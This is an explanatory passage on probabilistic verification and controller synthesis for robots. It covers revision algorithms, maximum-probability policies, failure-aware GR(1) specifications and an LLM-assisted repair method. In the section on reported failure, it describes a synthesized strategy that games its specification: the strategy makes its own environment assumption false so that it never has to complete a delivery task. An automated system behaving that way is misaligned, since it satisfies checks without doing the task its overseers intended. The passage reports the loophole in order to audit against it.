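*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* points out that model checking guarantees the safety of the real system only if the model contains all of that system's possible behaviors. Leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data would keep the model in the easier case, but it would also assume that a failure nobody has seen is impossible.

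Wide intervals are safer but can make the result useless. Tumova and colleagues describe this problem for an underwater vehicle in ocean currents. If engineers overestimate the currents, they may find no feasible plan, and if they underestimate them, the vehicle may be lost. The researchers therefore compute the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still carry out its task. The operator can then decide whether the sea is calm enough.

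The same reversal works for the door robot. If the false negative rate is 10%, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.9% for the probability of a collision before crossing to stay below 1%. If test errors are independent, about 330 closed-door tests without a false positive would establish this with 95% confidence.

An engineer may not need to know an error rate exactly to decide which kind of error to reduce. If the false positive rate is between 0.03 and 0.08, halving it would bring the collision probability down to between 1.6% and 4.3%. Halving the false negative rate instead would leave the collision probability between 3.1% and 7.8%. Reducing false positives is the better choice at every false positive rate in that range.

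## Revising the task or the hardware to raise the probability

If the satisfaction probability is too low, the engineer can change the task, the starting position or the hardware. Algorithms 3 to 6 in the 2015 paper search the Markov chain, and each suggests a different kind of revision that is likely to help.

### Forbidding a risky behavior

Algorithm 3 suggests a new safety condition.

1. For each state, compute the probability that the robot violates its specification within the next N steps.
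2. Take the states with the highest probabilities and find the behavior they share.
3. Propose a safety condition that forbids this behavior, starting with a specific condition and moving on to more general ones.

A specific condition leaves the robot more freedom, while a general one covers more of the risky states.

Suppose the door robot's door changes state with probability 0.1 at each step. Most collisions then begin with the robot waiting in the room while the sensor correctly reads "closed". At the next step the sensor falsely reads "open", and the robot drives at the door. This condition forbids that behavior:

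□(¬*reads-open* ⇒ (○*room* ⇔ *room*))

If the sensor reads "closed" now, the robot has to stay put for one more step, whatever the next reading is. Together with the original rule, this means the robot crosses only after two "open" readings in a row. With the earlier error rates, 5.3% of all "open" readings are wrong, but only 0.9% of those that directly follow another "open" reading. The condition has to use *reads-open*, not *open*, because the controller can act only on what the robot senses.

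The same condition does not help if the door is open or closed at random at every step, as in the earlier examples. The previous reading then gives no information about the door's current state, so the second reading is still wrong 5.3% of the time, and the robot just takes longer to cross.

A new condition can also make the task impossible. The door robot's specification assumes only that "open" readings occur infinitely often. A sensor that alternated forever between "open" and "closed" would satisfy this assumption but never give the robot the two consecutive "open" readings it needs to go through, so the synthesis algorithm would report that no controller exists. The engineer would have to add the assumption that two "open" readings in a row occur infinitely often.

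Even if a new controller exists, it may be worse than the old one, because Algorithm 3 examines the old controller's behavior and the new controller may avoid one danger by taking a route with others. The choice of N also matters. If N is very large, almost every state leads to a violation with a similar probability, and the riskiest states may have little in common. This revision is most useful when violations cluster in a few situations that the robot can avoid.

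### Choosing where to start

Algorithm 4 compares the starting configurations that the specification allows and picks the one with the highest satisfaction probability. This revision leaves the robot's goals and hardware unchanged, so it is the easiest to accept if the operator can choose where the robot starts.

The benefit of a better starting position usually fades over a long run. Suppose a robot has a 1% risk of failure in each round, and a better start removes the risk from the first round. The probability of completing 10 rounds rises from 0.904 to 0.914, but the probability of completing 100 rounds rises only from 0.366 to 0.370. With a time limit, a robot that starts far from the dangerous regions may also look safer only because it reaches them later.

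### Finding the component to improve

Algorithm 5 raises the reliability of one component at a time by a small amount and recomputes the satisfaction probability after each change. It then identifies the component whose improvement raises that probability most. This revision is useful when there is money for a better sensor or a better motor but not both.

The answer depends on the formula. The following table shows the effect of lowering each of the door robot's error rates by one percentage point, assuming the retry model and a door that is open half the time.

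| Change | Collides before crossing | Crosses within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26% | 63.7% |
| False positives: 5% to 4% | 4.26% | 63.9% |
| False negatives: 10% to 9% | 5.21% | 64.2% |
| Successful moves: 90% to 91% | 5.26% | 64.2% |

Reducing false positives is still the best way to prevent collisions, but fewer false negatives and better motors do more for a quick crossing.

The effect of a small change can also be misleading. In the patrol example, more reliable motion at first lowers the probability of avoiding the adversary, so Algorithm 5 would show no benefit from slightly better motors for a robot whose moves succeed only 20% of the time. The algorithm also gives a percentage point of reliability the same value for every component, although one more point may cost little for a sensor and a great deal for a motor.

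### Dropping a goal

Algorithm 6 computes which goal the robot is most likely to be pursuing when the first violation occurs, and suggests removing it. This makes sense when some goals are optional.

Removing the most dangerous goal can make the robot less safe. Suppose a robot visits an office, a laboratory and a storeroom in turn. Trips to the office and the laboratory each take 10 minutes and carry a 2% risk of a violation, while the trip to the storeroom takes an hour and carries a 3% risk. Algorithm 6 would pick the storeroom for removal. In an eight-hour shift, the robot completes six rounds of all three rooms, with a 65% chance of no violation. Without the storeroom, it makes 48 trips per shift, and its chance of no violation falls to 38%.

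### Why a person makes the final choice

Johnson and Kress-Gazit's method presents the revisions to a person as suggestions. A program that applied them automatically could eventually remove every goal, and the robot would then satisfy its specification by doing nothing.

To catch revisions that backfire, Johnson and Kress-Gazit recommend synthesizing a new controller from the revised specification, computing its satisfaction probability and comparing that with the old controller's. This would expose the useless door condition and the mistake with the storeroom. But when the revision drops a goal, the two probabilities describe different tasks. Even if the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, someone still has to decide whether a robot that no longer visits the storeroom is useful enough.

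In the patrol example, all four suggestions raised the probability, so the method can work. One example isn't enough to tell how often its suggestions fail.

The computation is often too slow for a robot in the middle of a task, though an engineer at a desk can wait for it. Finding a safety revision took 475 seconds when the adversary patrolled five regions and 3,526 seconds, almost an hour, when it patrolled eight. A single probability check on a model with nearly 25,000 states took 28 seconds. At that rate, testing ten components with Algorithm 5 would take about five minutes.

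### Synthesizing the most reliable controller

An engineer can give the error rates to the synthesis algorithm and have it find the best possible controller, instead of improving one designed for perfect hardware. This requires a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain in which the robot chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. A rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, and fixing a policy turns the process back into an ordinary Markov chain.

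In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) computed such policies for a small wheeled robot in a maze of corridors and intersections. The robot could follow a corridor, turn left, turn right or go straight, and each action sometimes took it to the wrong place. They ran 500 simulations of every available action in every state to estimate how often this happened. The result of a turn can depend on the direction from which the robot enters an intersection, so each state recorded the previous region as well as the current one.

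For each task, they then found the policy with the highest probability of success and tested it. In both tasks below, the robot had to reach a destination through permitted regions.

| Permitted regions | Predicted | Simulation (500 runs) | Real robot (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, or relatively safe with medical supplies | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Safe or relatively safe | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |

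The real robot's results are close to the predictions, but 35 runs are too few for a precise test. The first row's eight successes in 35 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 39%.

The maximum probability of success also shows whether a different controller could do better. The four revision algorithms don't provide this information, because a low probability for one synthesized controller doesn't rule out a better one. If the best policy succeeds only 23% of the time, no other choice among the same actions will do better, so the engineer has to improve the actions themselves or relax the task.

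The slowest synthesis on a 52-state model took 0.059 seconds, while building the model by simulation took about eight hours.

In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) extended the approach to all of LTL, including goals the robot must reach repeatedly. Their algorithm combines the model with an automaton for the formula, as in model checking. It then finds groups of states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula, and computes the policy most likely to reach one of them.

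In their example, a robot repeatedly picks up an assignment to observe an event in one of two regions. In one, it sees the event on only 80% of visits, so it may have to return several times. The combined model had 780 states, and the algorithm took about seven seconds to find a policy that succeeds with probability 1. In the worst case, however, the size of the automaton for the formula is doubly exponential in the number of propositions.

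Both methods assume the robot always knows which region it is in. In the maze, radio tags at the boundaries between regions provided this information. Ding and colleagues also let properties of a region, such as whether a road is blocked, vary at random, but they define success by what the robot observes, so a road counts as open if the robot observes it to be open.

False readings are harder to include because the policy must not depend on facts that the robot can't sense. The door robot's Markov chain has a state in which the door is closed but the sensor reads "open". An ordinary policy could choose to wait in that state and to cross when the door really is open, but the robot can't tell the two states apart. Johnson and Kress-Gazit avoid this problem because their controller is already fixed and uses only the readings. Finding the best policy that uses only the readings requires a *partially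 observable* Markov decision process. In 2012, Lahijanian and colleagues described generating such a policy from a probabilistic temporal logic formula as an unsolved problem.

A maximum-probability policy is the best one only for the error rates used to compute it. A controller synthesized for perfect hardware doesn't depend on those rates, so a wrong estimate affects the computed probability but not what the robot does.

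### Treating reported failure as an input

Robots can often detect that an action has failed, for example when a motion planner finds no route. A controller that receives reports of these failures as inputs can respond to each in a prescribed way, such as by trying again or landing. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesize controllers of this kind from GR(1) specifications without needing error rates.

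In a model without probabilities, the environment can make every attempt fail, and no controller can guarantee success in that case. One solution is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. The specification can express this with a flag that goes up when the robot attempts an action and stays up until the action succeeds. The assumption then rules out a flag that stays up forever without further successes.

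This assumption creates the same kind of loophole that the robot exploits when it blocks its own door. If the door robot tries to cross once, fails and never tries again, the flag stays up without any further success. The robot has made the assumption false, so it never has to reach the hall. In a simulated delivery task, Conner and colleagues found a synthesized strategy that did almost exactly this. It eventually kept activating the skill for placing an item without moving the robot again, so it could never finish the delivery.

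Conner and colleagues wrote an auditing program that searches a synthesized strategy for cycles from which the goal is unreachable. If it finds one, their software does not turn the strategy into an executable controller. They also recommend a different specification, which requires that the robot either reach its goal or encounter a failure again and again. Across six comparisons in four domains, only this specification, without the flag, produced executable controllers with both encodings they tested.

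The recommended specification guarantees that the robot reaches its goal only if failures eventually stop. A strategy can therefore pass the audit and still miss the goal if failures keep occurring at the wrong moments. But if every possible outcome of an action has a fixed probability above zero, and the goal remains reachable from every state, the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. This doesn't apply to a permanent fault such as a broken motor, because the probability of success is then zero.

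Position tracking on a real quadcopter sometimes dropped out, and the controller then carried out the planned response to failure. But Conner and colleagues rely on the robot's other software to report failures accurately. When the door sensor falsely reads "open", it reports no failure, so this approach does not protect against the door robot's most dangerous error.

### Language models that propose repairs

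Kress-Gazit's group has also worked on repairs a robot can make during a run. The 2024 recovery method generates a new skill when an assumption fails, but its search is too slow for large models. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose the skill and formal methods to check it.

In one of their examples, a robot carries a cup between two tables and must never bring an empty cup into a certain region. The cup unexpectedly becomes empty while the robot is on its way there. The repair is a new skill that takes the robot back, so it can put the cup down and wait for someone to refill it.

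The system finds such a repair in four steps:

1. A language model describes the robot's propositions and its current strategy in ordinary English.
2. The language model receives these descriptions, the task and the violated assumption, and proposes new skills.
3. A program checks the format of the proposal. A synthesis tool then relaxes the violated assumption, adds the new skills and tests whether a controller exists.
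4. If no controller exists, the system works out which safety condition the skills would break or which goal they would leave unreachable. It sends this explanation to the language model, which tries again.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations, with three runs each. The system made a successful repair within five attempts in 35 of the 36 runs (97%). The success rate fell to 72% without the explanations of what went wrong, and to 56% without the descriptions in English. In the smallest workspace, a repair took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the older method. In the three larger workspaces, the older method never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. When the researchers removed the limit for one case, the older method used up its memory after more than five hours.

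Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the speed comparison is not entirely fair, because the language model ran on heavily optimized graphics processors and the older method ran on an ordinary processor. But they used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, and current models are much more capable.

A wrong proposal wastes time, but the check rejects it if it leaves the specification unrealizable. The check tests only realizability, so a repaired specification could still have the kind of loophole that Conner and colleagues found, and the resulting strategy needs an audit as well. The system also doesn't compute how often the new skill will fail. An engineer could estimate that from tests and compare the satisfaction probability of different repairs, as Johnson and Kress-Gazit do with their revisions.

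INPROVF can run without a person's approval at every step because it adds skills and leaves the robot's goals and safety rules in place. Automating the removal of a goal would be unsafe, even with a faster search.
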